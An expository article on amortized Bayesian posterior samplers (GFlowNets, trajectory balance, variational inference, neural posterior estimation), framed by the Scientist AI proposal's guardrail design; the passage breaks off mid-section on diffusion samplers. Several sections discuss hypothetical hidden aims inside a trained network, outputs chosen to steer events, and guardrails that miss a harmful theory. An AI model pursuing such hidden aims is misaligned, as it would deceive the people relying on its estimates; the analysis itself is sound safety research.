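# Amortized posterior samplers: what their training objectives guarantee and what finite training delivers

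## Bayesian posteriors, trained samplers and the Scientist AI proposal

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each hypothesis that might explain the data and updates those probabilities using Bayes' theorem as more data come in. Outside small problems, nobody can apply the theorem exactly, because it requires a sum over all possible hypotheses. An amortized posterior sampler is one way around this. It is a neural network that, after one long training run, can draw hypotheses with little computation, in roughly the proportions that Bayes' theorem prescribes. Several methods train such networks by minimizing an objective that reaches its minimum only when the network draws hypotheses in exactly those proportions.

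This property now matters in AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators have proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities and pursue no goals. They rest part of the case for its safety on what such a network outputs at the minimum of its training objective. Actual training stops short of that minimum, usually by an unknown distance. Assessing the argument in that case first requires some probability theory.

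### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Every hypothesis h starts with a prior probability P(h), which expresses how plausible it is before anyone looks at the data. Its likelihood, P(data | h), is the probability of obtaining the data at hand if h is true. The product of the two is the unnormalized weight:

R(h) = P(h) × P(data | h)

The letter R stands for "reward", the name that this quantity has in work on generative flow networks, a family of amortized samplers. The weights do not in general add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, the normalizing constant Z, gives the posterior:

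P(h | data) = R(h) / Z, where Z = Σ R(h′) over all hypotheses h′

In Scientist AI, the hypotheses are theories about how some part of the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a prior under which a theory's probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. A theory that needs ten more bits than its rival therefore starts with 1/1,024 of its rival's probability, and has to make up the difference by fitting the data better. The paper leaves open which language the theories should be written in, which matters because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another.

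Users mostly want answers rather than theories. The posterior predictive is the probability of an answer y to a question x, averaged over all the theories, with each theory counting in proportion to its posterior:

P(y | x, data) = Σ P(h | data) × P(y | x, h)

The reason for wanting a posterior is to average over theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful. Averaging over both gives an intermediate probability of harm, which is appropriate when we don't know which theory is right. Bengio and colleagues point out that the usual ways of training neural networks don't ensure this averaging, because a learner that puts all its probability on the harmless theory scores just as well on their objectives.

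### Four theories, and why the sum is hard

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action in a domain with four rival theories, A, B, C and D. The action is almost certainly safe under A, B and C, but very probably harmful under D.

| Theory | Unnormalized weight | Posterior probability | Probability of harm from the action, if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
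| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The normalizing constant Z is 12 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 20, and each posterior probability is a weight divided by Z. The ratios between these probabilities do not depend on Z, so A is twelve times as probable as D whatever other theories exist. But A's probability of 0.60 assumes that the list is complete. Adding a fifth theory with weight 20 would double Z and halve all four posterior probabilities.

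The sum is easy to compute with four theories but infeasible with realistic ones, because theories are combinations of smaller statements and the number of combinations grows exponentially. A hundred yes-or-no statements already allow about 10^30 combinations. Bengio and colleagues use the example of rain and wet grass. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but computing the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over all the other kinds of weather that might have wetted the lawn, and over circumstances the question leaves out, such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers. The posterior predictive is also a sum over all theories, so it is hard to compute for the same reason.

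In a system this ambitious, even the unnormalized weight can be too hard to compute. Theories and data each cover only some aspects of the world, which leaves many variables unstated. Computing the likelihood then requires a sum too long to carry out, and in the 2025 design a neural network may have to estimate it. The estimates tend to be too low for theories that need a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues compare this to scientists' use of chemical theories for large molecules, where the equations of quantum physics are more general but take too much computation to solve. The comparison is fair, but errors in the likelihood mean that the target a sampler trains towards may differ from the true posterior even before the sampler adds any error of its own.

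### Searching afresh or training once

The standard way to handle an intractable sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes as background to its own method. MCMC starts from some hypothesis and makes a small random change to it. A rule that compares the two hypotheses then determines whether the chain moves to the changed one or stays put. The comparison typically needs only the ratio of their weights, so Z cancels out. For a move from theory A to theory D, the rule compares 12 with 1. Over a long enough run, the chain visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

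Running an MCMC chain for long enough is difficult because posteriors often have several modes, regions of high probability separated by regions of low probability. A chain that moves in small steps seldom crosses from one mode to another. Jain and colleagues note that when the modes are small and far apart in a high-dimensional space, MCMC can take exponentially longer to sample from all of them. A chain stuck in one mode can still appear to have converged. Each chain also samples from only one posterior, so a query with new conditions requires a new chain.

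Amortization does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network on many queries. Drawing a sample or computing a probability then takes little more computation than running the network. A network that has learned regularities among the hypotheses may also be able to assign sensible probabilities to configurations that did not appear in training. However, any errors that remain after training carry over into its answers. A user who distrusts an MCMC result can run the chain longer, whereas improving an amortized sampler's answer takes more training or extra computation at query time, an option Bengio and colleagues also plan for.

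According to the Scientist AI proposal, another advantage of this kind of training is that it isn't limited by data. A network that imitates human text can become only as accurate as the supply of text allows. A sampler can generate its own practice hypotheses, and the training program can score them against weights that it computes, so a bigger network and a longer run should always bring the sampler closer to the posterior. The proposal therefore claims that Scientist AI would become more trustworthy with more computing power. The experimental support for this was thin in 2025. The proposal acknowledges that researchers had tried these inference methods only on specialized theories that were short enough for networks far smaller than those of frontier AI systems.

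### How far a sampler is from the posterior

To say that a sampler is close to the posterior one needs a measure of distance. Write P for the posterior and Q for the distribution from which the sampler actually draws. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, and it comes to half the sum of the differences over single hypotheses:

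TV(Q, P) = max over events E of |Q(E) − P(E)| = ½ Σ |Q(h) − P(h)|

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. It is not symmetric, so it comes in two directions. Reverse KL averages over the sampler's draws, forward KL over the posterior's:

Reverse: KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(h) log [Q(h) / P(h)]

Forward: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(h) log [P(h) / Q(h)]

All three measures are zero exactly when Q and P are identical, but they can rank two imperfect samplers differently. An untrained network that draws each of the four theories with probability 0.25 has a total variation distance of 0.35 from the posterior, equal to its shortfall on theory A, which should have probability 0.60. With natural logarithms, its reverse KL is about 0.41 and its forward KL about 0.35 (the match with the total variation distance is a coincidence). Estimating the reverse KL requires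 draws from the sampler, which are always available, while estimating the forward KL requires draws from the posterior, which are not.

### Scientist AI in 2025 and in 2026

The 2025 design has two main parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that explain the observations, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. Each theory is a causal model, made up of a set of statements in ordinary or formal language and the causal relations among them. The inference machine takes a question X, with its context, and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories.

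The proposal separates the world model from the inference machine because describing a world can be much easier than answering questions about it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can be trained on games generated from the rules. Similarly, the world model would supply synthetic cases for training the inference machine. Both parts are neural networks that approximate a Bayesian quantity, so amortization error can enter both the choice of theories and the answers.

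One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action does harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The four-theory example is a small version of this, in which the decision depends on the harm estimate, which in turn depends on how much probability the sampler gives to D.

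*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reorganizes the proposal around the Predictor, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the organization to which Bengio and several of his co-authors belong, gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with 0.05 as the answer. The Predictor's training data records measurements and proven theorems as facts. It records almost everything else as a communication event, "so-and-so wrote X", and the truth of X is a latent (unobserved) variable that the Predictor must estimate.

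The Explainer, a network that works alongside the Predictor, proposes latent statements relevant to a query. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the proposed statements, and the system averages its answers over several sets of them. The system can also skip the Explainer and answer directly, which is faster but less reliable. Averaging over all possible statements is infeasible, so the Explainer directs computation to the ones that matter, but it does not determine whether they are true. When a record contains someone's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals.

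The guardrail in this version compares the probability of harm if the system releases its prediction with the probability of harm if it withholds it. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance of success. The guardrail then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the system withholds the figure.

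The 2025 world model is a network that samples whole theories. In the 2026 paper, the Explainer is the component that learns to sample, although the posterior over causal models is still part of the definition of the right answer. Roughly, a theory that the 2025 world model never generates corresponds to a latent statement that the 2026 Explainer never proposes, although the Predictor might still take account of that statement in a direct answer. The 2026 paper does not specify a particular training loss, and requires only that the objective be zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else.

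### One right answer

The claim is about a system that has reached the point where that objective is zero. By Bayes' theorem, the prior, the data and the query determine a single number as the answer. The system returns that number and cannot choose a different one for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues consider this critical because, if several answers counted as equally correct, a hidden process inside the network could select the one that steers events without worsening its training score.

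The claim has exceptions, which both papers acknowledge. A conditional probability is a ratio, and when the condition has probability zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. The 2025 remedy is to detect impossible or contradictory conditions and reject the query. Another exception is a forecast that influences its own outcome. A published price forecast moves the market, for example, and several different forecasts may each come true if published. In the 2026 design, the Predictor answers the question of what will happen if the system releases the value q, which again has one correct answer. Several values may still be self-consistent, but ordinary program code around the Predictor selects among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

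The posterior is unique only for a given prior and body of data, and it can be wrong if either is poor. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accordingly define honesty as faithfulness to the posterior, so an honest system can still be mistaken.

Bengio and colleagues state the larger reservation directly after the claim in the 2025 paper. In practice, they write, "the learned neural network will not be a global optimum." They describe the guarantee as asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of growing computation, and include handling the remaining error in their research plan.

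The uniqueness of the minimum doesn't determine which distribution a sampler with that error has learned. In the four-theory example, only the posterior itself is at distance zero from the posterior, but infinitely many distributions are at a total variation distance of 0.05. One of them moves 0.05 of probability from A to D, which raises D to 0.10. Another moves 0.05 from D to A, which lowers D to zero. The two samplers are equally good by this measure, but only the first gives any probability to D, the one theory under which the action is dangerous.

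### No hidden aims, and reliable estimates of harm

The Scientist AI proposal involves two assurances. The first is that the system has no hidden aims, meaning that nothing in it selects outputs for their consequences. The second is that its harm estimates are reliable, so a guardrail that passes an action as safe is seldom wrong. The two are easy to conflate at the exact optimum, because a system that returned the exact posterior would have no room for hidden aims and its harm estimates would be as good as the prior and the data permit. A system that falls short of the optimum needs a separate argument for each assurance.

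The 2026 paper makes two arguments, one for safety and one for accuracy. The safety argument does not require the network to have converged. No part of the training signal depends on what happens in the world after the system releases its predictions, so training does not directly favour a network that uses them to steer events. Bengio and colleagues add a theorem that bounds, under stated assumptions, the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor. The harms they have in mind require a long series of false all-clears that all promote the same outcome.

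The accuracy argument, which concerns the reliability of the estimates, is asymptotic. It assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive in use. Until then, the recommended safeguards are cautious thresholds and abstention. The safety argument explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

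Partial convergence produces this kind of mistake. A sampler could have no aims at all and still miss theory D because it never came up during training. Its guardrail would then evaluate the proposed action using only theories A, B and C.

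## Generative flow networks and their exact optimum

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is an amortized sampler that builds hypotheses piece by piece. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) developed the method for drug discovery in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. They wanted varied batches of promising molecules for laboratory tests, because the score that ranked the molecules was only a rough proxy for how they would perform. They trained a network to draw each molecule with probability proportional to its score, because ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward, tends to settle on one molecule or a few similar ones. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, pointed out that if the score is prior times likelihood, the same training produces a sampler for the Bayesian posterior.

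### Building a hypothesis in steps

Construction starts from an empty object, the initial state s₀. At each step the network adds one piece, such as a fragment of a molecule or a statement of a theory, and moves from a state s to a larger state s′. An exit action ends the process and leaves a finished hypothesis h. The sequence from s₀ to h is a trajectory, τ. Because steps only add pieces, a trajectory never returns to an earlier state, so the states and steps form a directed acyclic graph (one-way arrows without loops). The theoretical study *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) still uses this definition.

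Only finished hypotheses have a reward, R(h), which for a posterior sampler is the unnormalized weight. The network learns a forward policy, P_F(s′ | s), which is the probability of moving from s to s′. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives P_F(τ), the probability of the trajectory. The probability that the sampler draws h is the sum over all the trajectories that end there:

Q(h) = Σ P_F(τ) over all trajectories τ that end in h

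This sum can have millions of terms. A theory of ten statements whose order does not matter has 10! = 3,628,800 trajectories, while a theory of one statement has only one. Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved that a method which treats every construction order as a separate object draws h with probability proportional to n(h) × R(h), where n(h) is the number of trajectories leading to h. In chemistry, this makes large molecules exponentially too likely. In a sampler over theories, the same error would favour long theories, working against a prior that favours short ones.

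GFlowNets correct for this with a backward policy, P_B(s | s′), a probability distribution over the states that could have come one step before s′. Followed from h back to s₀, this policy divides the reward of h among all the trajectories that end at h. If it gives equal probability to all possible previous states, each of the 3,628,800 orders gets an equal share.

### From flows to a training loss

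The word "flow" refers to a comparison with water in pipes. A quantity Z enters at s₀, divides at each state among the possible next steps, and leaves at the finished hypotheses, with R(h) flowing out at h. Write F(s → s′) for the flow along a step and F(s) for the total flow through a state. The flow-matching condition is that as much flows into each intermediate state as flows out of it, and that the flow into each finished hypothesis equals its reward:

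Σ F(s → s′) over all previous states s = Σ F(s′ → s″) over all next states s″

Σ F(s → h) over all previous states s = R(h)

Suppose the sampler chooses each step with probability proportional to that step's flow, so that P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s). It then passes through any state s with probability F(s) / Z. Bengio, Jain and colleagues prove this by induction from s₀, where the probability is one. The flow at a finished hypothesis h is R(h), so the sampler ends there with probability R(h) / Z.

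To turn the condition into a loss, they take the squared difference between the logarithms of inflow and outflow. The logarithms prevent numerical trouble, since flows near s₀ can be exponentially larger than flows near the end. The loss is still expensive, because computing the inflow means running the network on every possible previous state. The detailed-balance condition of Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues avoids these sums by considering a single step:

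F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

Both sides equal the flow along the step from s to s′. The left side computes it as a share of the total flow leaving s, and the right side computes it as a share of the total flow arriving at s′. At a finished hypothesis h, R(h) replaces F(h).

Multiplying the detailed-balance conditions for all the steps of a trajectory cancels the flows through intermediate states, which appear once on each side. The result is the trajectory-balance condition, where P_B(τ | h) is the product of the backward probabilities along τ:

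Z × P_F(τ) = R(h) × P_B(τ | h)

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, made this condition into a loss. For a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in h = sₙ, it is:

L_TB(τ) = ( log { [Z_θ × P_F(s₁ | s₀; θ) × … × P_F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁; θ)] / [R(h) × P_B(s₀ | s₁; θ) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ; θ)] } )²

Here θ stands for the trainable parameters. One of them sets Z_θ, the network's estimate of the normalizing constant, which removes the need to sum over all hypotheses.

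In each training iteration, the program draws a trajectory, usually from the current forward policy or from a flattened version that makes unlikely steps more frequent. It then computes the loss and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Whitammer and colleagues found that Z_θ should have a higher learning rate than the policies, and in some experiments they made it a hundred times as high.

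### Why zero loss gives the exact posterior

Suppose that the loss is zero on every trajectory. The logarithm is then zero, so the ratio inside it is one, and every trajectory τ that ends in h satisfies

Z_θ × P_F(τ) = R(h) × P_B(τ | h)

Summing these equations over all trajectories that end in a given h gives Z_θ × Q(h) on the left, because Q(h) is by definition the sum of P_F(τ) over those trajectories. The right side becomes R(h) times the sum of P_B(τ | h).

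That sum is one. A walk that starts at h and moves backwards according to P_B can't loop, because the graph has no loops, and it can stop only at s₀, the one state without a previous state. Every trajectory from s₀ to h is one possible course of this walk, and the probabilities of all its possible courses add up to one. Hence

Z_θ × Q(h) = R(h)

This equation holds for every h, so we can sum it over all hypotheses. The left side becomes Z_θ, because the probabilities Q(h) sum to one, and the right side becomes Σ R(h) = Z. So Z_θ = Z and Q(h) = R(h) / Z, which is the posterior.

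The proof works for any backward policy, so the optimum fixes the probability of each hypothesis but not the order in which it is constructed. Two networks that both return the exact posterior may therefore differ in how they construct hypotheses. Whitammer and colleagues note that fixing the backward policy leaves exactly one optimal forward policy for all the states that the sampler reaches. When they trained both policies together on a grid, where each step moves along one axis, the networks tended to complete all their moves along one axis before starting on the other. The distribution over endpoints at the optimum is the same whether the backward policy is fixed or learned.

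The proof applies to a trained network only under several conditions. The reward must be positive because the loss contains its logarithm, although a small smoothing constant can relax this requirement. The loss must be zero on every trajectory, so in practice the training distribution must give every trajectory a nonzero probability. The network must be expressive enough to represent a forward policy that satisfies all the equations at once. Finally, the optimizer must find the global minimum, and the proof does not show that gradient descent will do so.

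On a problem of realistic size, no one can verify the second condition directly from a training run. The molecule task of Bengio, Jain and colleagues had up to 10^16 states, and they trained on at most a million molecules, about one for every ten billion states. Everywhere else, the network has to generalize from the rewards observed in training. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues expect this to fail when the modes are scattered without any pattern. A GFlowNet should then not do much better than MCMC, because it would have to visit every region to learn the rewards there.

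On small problems, researchers can compute Z and compare the sampler with its target. Whitammer and colleagues used two grids, each with 4,096 possible endpoints, high rewards near the corners and wide low-reward areas between them. Training converged to the same stable minimum with all three losses, though flow matching tended to take longest. This is good evidence that the theory describes real training, but only when there are enough training trajectories to cover the endpoints many times over, as there are with a million trajectories and 4,096 endpoints.

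### The four theories as two choices

The example with theories A, B, C and D, whose weights are 12, 5, 2 and 1, becomes a small GFlowNet if the sampler reaches a theory through two binary choices. It first chooses between the pairs {A, B} and {C, D}, then chooses a theory within the pair. Only one trajectory leads to each theory, so every backward probability is one and drops out of the loss.

The flow into the first pair is 12 + 5 = 17, and the flow into the second is 2 + 1 = 3. At the optimum, the sampler therefore chooses the first pair with probability 17/20 and the second with probability 3/20.

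| Theory | First choice | Second choice | Probability of the theory | Multiplied by Z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17/20 | 12/17 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 12 |
| B | 17/20 | 5/17 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 5 |
| C | 3/20 | 2/3 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2 |
| D | 3/20 | 1/3 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1 |

The last column reproduces the weights, so the loss is zero on all four trajectories.

An untrained network might make every choice with probability 1/2. Even if it already had the right value of Z_θ, its losses would be 0.77 for A, 0 for B, 0.84 for C and 2.59 for D. The network happens to sample B with its correct posterior probability, 0.25, but B's zero loss gives no information about the other three theories. D's loss is large because the network draws it five times as often as it should. A training step on D's trajectory lowers Z_θ and the probability of both choices that lead to D. Later steps on the other trajectories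 then have to bring Z_θ back up.

The first choice is harder to learn because it depends on the totals 17 and 3, whereas choosing between A and B requires only the ratio of their weights. In a realistic graph, an early choice depends on the total weight of all the theories the sampler could still build after it, and such totals are as intractable as Z itself. The network has to learn them from the trajectories it samples. If training never reaches D, for example, the loss on the other three trajectories can be zero even when Z_θ = 19 and the sampler gives D zero probability.

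### Trading bias against variance

The losses share an optimum but differ in how rewards affect the early choices during training. A detailed-balance update compares neighbouring states, so it depends on the network's own estimate of the flow further along. While that estimate is wrong, the update is biased, and a newly discovered reward may take many updates to affect the flow at s₀. A trajectory-balance update applies the reward directly to every step. But it also depends on all the random choices in the trajectory, so when trajectories are long, updates can differ widely between samples (high variance).

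Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, proposed a compromise called subtrajectory balance. It applies the balance condition to any stretch of a trajectory, from state sᵢ to a later state sⱼ:

F(sᵢ) × P_F(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ) × … × P_F(sⱼ | sⱼ₋₁) = F(sⱼ) × P_B(sᵢ | sᵢ₊₁) × … × P_B(sⱼ₋₁ | sⱼ)

The loss for a stretch is again the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. A trajectory of n steps contains n(n + 1)/2 stretches, and the training program averages their losses, weighting each stretch by λ raised to the power of its length. As λ approaches zero, this average approaches the detailed balance loss, which uses only single steps. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the trajectory balance loss, which uses only the complete trajectory. Using all the stretches adds little computation, because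 one pass through the network supplies the terms for all of them.

To measure the trade-off, Madan and colleagues trained a sampler on an 8 × 8 grid and compared updates computed from 64 trajectories with updates computed from 1,024. The small-batch updates agreed best with the large-batch ones under detailed balance, less well under subtrajectory balance, and worst under trajectory balance. The researchers then used the large-batch trajectory-balance update as a reference because it is unbiased. In the middle of training, the small-batch update from subtrajectory balance, though biased, was closer to this reference than the small-batch update from trajectory balance.

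This bias affects the direction of each update but does not shift the optimum. A subtrajectory loss of zero everywhere implies a trajectory-balance loss of zero, so the same proof applies. Finite training can still produce sharply different results. When Madan and colleagues made the rewards between the corners of the grid even smaller, networks trained with trajectory balance did not find all the modes on grids larger than 8 × 8, while those trained with subtrajectory balance still performed well.

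They also tested protein design, generating 2,048 sequences of 237 amino acids. The best hundred had a mean predicted fluorescence score of 1.18 with subtrajectory balance, against 0.76 with trajectory balance. This is weak evidence that the network samples the posterior more accurately, because a sampler can produce excellent top candidates and still draw the rest in the wrong proportions. Their molecule experiments used a more relevant measure, the correlation between log R(h) and the log of the sampler's probability of h on held-out molecules. For an exact sampler the two differ only by the constant log Z, so the correlation is one. Subtrajectory balance did best on this measure too.

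*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) chooses the backward policy to give more credit to substructures that valuable objects share. It trains the backward policy first, freezes it, and then trains the forward policy with trajectory balance. This procedure preserves the exact optimum. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses partial trajectories in training methods from reinforcement learning.

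### Taking the data as input

The sampler described so far is good for only one posterior, since its weights depend on one body of data. In a conditional GFlowNet, the data x become an input to the network. Jain and colleagues write the reward as R(x, h) and replace the single number Z_θ with a function Z_θ(x), because each x has its own normalizing constant. The condition is then

Z(x) × Q(h | x) = R(x, h) for every x and every h

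Suppose that a new observation has probability 0.1 under theory A, 0.2 under B, 0.5 under C and 1 under D. The weights become 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, and Z falls from 20 to 4.2. The posterior probability of D rises from 0.05 to about 0.24. A conditional network that has learned to use observations of this kind should change the probabilities for its first choice from 17/20 and 3/20 to 11/21 and 10/21 without further training.

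Its estimate of Z is also useful because the ratio 4.2/20 = 0.21 is the probability of the new observation averaged over the four theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities before that observation. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues regard this ability to estimate otherwise intractable sums as an important contribution of conditional networks.

Jain and colleagues also describe a simpler way to amortize an average. A second network is trained with squared error to predict, from x, a quantity that depends on both x and a randomly drawn h. The mean minimizes squared error, so the network learns the average over draws of h without the average being computed explicitly. If the draws come from a posterior sampler, this gives a fast estimate of a posterior predictive probability.

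For a conditional network, the zero-loss proof applies separately to each x. Its conditions are much harder to meet than for a single posterior, because training has to cover every combination of data and trajectory, and one set of parameters must represent all the posteriors.

### The equivalence with reinforcement learning

A system that maximized only reward in the four-theory example would choose A every time. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning discourages this by adding a bonus for unpredictable choices, measured by the policy's entropy. Bengio, Jain and colleagues showed that this gives the same sampler as a GFlowNet if each hypothesis has only one trajectory. Otherwise the extra factor n(h) appears, and GFlowNet researchers concluded that the two methods were equivalent only in the single-trajectory case.

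Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues showed in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) that this conclusion was wrong. They fix the backward policy and reward each construction step from s to s′ with log P_B(s | s′) and the final step with an additional log R(h). With an entropy coefficient of exactly one and no discounting, the optimal policy is the GFlowNet's forward policy, and the optimal value of a state s is log F(s). The step rewards cancel the factor n(h). For the ten-statement theory with a uniform backward policy, they add up to −log 3,628,800 on every trajectory, which offsets the number of trajectories.

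For any policy, the total value from s₀ is

value = log Z − KL(policy's trajectories ‖ optimal trajectories)

In the four-theory example, log Z is log 20 ≈ 2.996. A policy that always chooses A has an average log weight of 2.485 and no entropy bonus. Drawing all four theories equally gives an average log weight of 1.197 and a bonus of 1.386. The total, 2.583, is 0.413 below log Z, and this shortfall is the reverse KL divergence already computed for this sampler. Sampling from the posterior gives the maximum, 1.963 + 1.033 = 2.996. When several trajectories lead to the same hypothesis, the shortfall is at least as large as the reverse KL divergence between the sampler and the posterior over hypotheses, so a nearly optimal policy is close to the posterior by that measure. When trajectories are drawn from the sampler's own policy, the average trajectory-balance update for the forward policy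 also points in the direction that reduces this divergence.

The result explains why reinforcement learning had done badly in earlier comparisons. According to Tiapkin and colleagues, those experiments gave no reward for intermediate steps and did not set the entropy coefficient to one, so they converged to the wrong distribution. With the corrected rewards, Munchausen DQN, a standard algorithm, approached the target on test grids faster than GFlowNet losses that used the same uniform backward policy. Subtrajectory balance still did better in some cases with a learned backward policy, which the theorem does not cover. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also links GFlowNets to reinforcement learning without the entropy bonus, by evaluating a random policy.

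### A reward without a goal in the world

This equivalence means that training a GFlowNet with a fixed backward policy is a reinforcement-learning problem. The safety argument that a GFlowNet can't acquire goals because it isn't a reinforcement learner therefore fails. Any difference between a GFlowNet and an agent has to come from their actions and rewards.

Jain and colleagues observe that the actions are part of the sampler's internal computation. Adding a statement to a theory changes nothing outside the computer. The reward of the finished theory depends on the prior and on existing data, so the sampler cannot increase its reward by making a theory come true. An agent whose reward depends on events can increase it by influencing them.

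The minimum of the trajectory-balance loss is zero whether the weights are large or small, so the loss measures only disagreement with the weights. In the reinforcement-learning version, the best achievable value is log Z, which increases with the weights. Both versions lead to the same sampler as long as the weights are fixed. The choice between them matters if the sampler's outputs can change the weights, because maximizing value would then favour outputs that raised them, while minimizing the loss would not favour higher weights as such.

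Outputs can influence later rewards even in ordinary applications. In one experiment by Bengio, Jain and colleagues, the network proposed 200 molecules per round. A docking program scored them, and the scores helped retrain the model that supplied the reward for the next round, so the target was fixed only within a round. A posterior sampler that chose experiments and then trained on their results would also influence its later rewards. The argument that its reward is independent of its effects would hold only within each round of training.

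Some alignment researchers argue that a training objective does not determine what the trained network pursues. They think a network could develop an internal process with its own aim, as long as that process also kept the loss low, and they call this possibility mesa-optimization. The safety argument in the 2026 Scientist AI paper gives reason to think such an aim is less likely, but it does not rule out one that arises by accident and raises the loss only slightly. The zero-loss proof can't resolve this dispute because it constrains the probabilities of the sampler's outputs, not the computation that produces them.

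## Variational inference and the direction of the divergence

Variational inference approximates a posterior by optimization. It starts from a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and adjusts their parameters to bring the sampler as close as possible to the posterior, usually as measured by the KL divergence. The two directions of this divergence penalize different errors, so samplers trained with different directions can be wrong in very different ways when they stop short of the same optimum.

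### The evidence lower bound

The definition of reverse KL contains the posterior P(h), which nobody can compute. Substituting P(h) = R(h) / Z isolates the part that causes the trouble:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(h) log [Q(h) / R(h)] + log Z

The first term on the right needs only the unnormalized weights, and log Z doesn't depend on the sampler. Moving the terms around gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

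ELBO(Q) = Σ Q(h) log [R(h) / Q(h)] = log Z − KL(Q ‖ P)

Statisticians call Z the evidence because it is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log Z. Any change to the sampler that raises the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. The ELBO reaches its maximum, log Z, only when the sampler matches the posterior exactly.

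Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes the ELBO. In the four-theory example, the maximum is log 20 ≈ 2.996. A sampler that never draws D but draws A, B and C in the correct proportions to one another has an ELBO of log 19 ≈ 2.944.

That second number is hard to recognize as a failure because log Z is unknown in a real problem, so an ELBO of 2.944 could be the best possible value. *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks* (Zimmermann, Lindsten and colleagues, 2022) reports this average as its performance measure when no draws from the target are available. The average can rank samplers, but it doesn't show how far the best one is from the posterior. The individual draws don't reveal the failure either, because log [R(h) / Q(h)] is the same for every h that the sampler without D draws, as it would be at the exact posterior.

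To maximize the ELBO, the training program draws hypotheses from the sampler, computes log [R(h) / Q(h)] for each, and makes those with above-average values more probable. This requires computing the unnormalized weight R(h) and the sampler's probability Q(h) for any hypothesis drawn. In the amortized version, the network also takes the data as input, and training maximizes the average ELBO over many datasets.

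### Training on simulated pairs

Forward KL is the difference between two sums:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(h) log P(h) − Σ P(h) log Q(h)

The sampler appears only in the second sum, so minimizing forward KL means maximizing the average log probability the sampler gives to hypotheses drawn from the posterior. These draws are not directly available, but a simulator can supply them indirectly. The training program draws a hypothesis h from the prior, then generates data x as if h were true. Among simulated pairs with the same x, the hypotheses are distributed according to the posterior P(h | x), so the h in each pair is a correct posterior draw for its x.

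Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a network on such pairs. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, write its objective as the forward KL averaged over data:

average over x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x)) = constant − average over pairs (h, x) of log Q(h | x)

With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the network that minimizes the objective gives the exact posterior for almost every x that the simulator can generate. The objective doesn't constrain the network's output for data that the simulator would never produce. Training requires a simulator and a prior to sample from, but no likelihood evaluations. This suits cosmology and particle physics, where researchers can simulate an observation but can't compute its probability.

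The wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995, uses the same idea. It trains a generative model together with a network that infers hidden causes from data. In the sleep phase, the generative model produces causes and data, and the inference network learns to recover the causes. Because this simulator is learned, the inference network's optimum is the posterior under the generative model, which may still describe the world poorly. In the 2025 Scientist AI design, the world model generates synthetic cases for the inference machine, so the optimum also depends on a learned model.

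### Diffusion samplers

GFlowNets began with objects assembled from discrete pieces. A diffusion sampler draws hypotheses that are points in a continuous space, such as the positions of atoms in a molecule. It starts from random noise x₀ and moves the point in a series of small steps. At each step the network receives the current point and the step number and returns a shift f_θ, and the program adds a little fresh noise:

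xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f_θ(xₜ, t) × Δt + σ × √Δt × (Gaussian noise)

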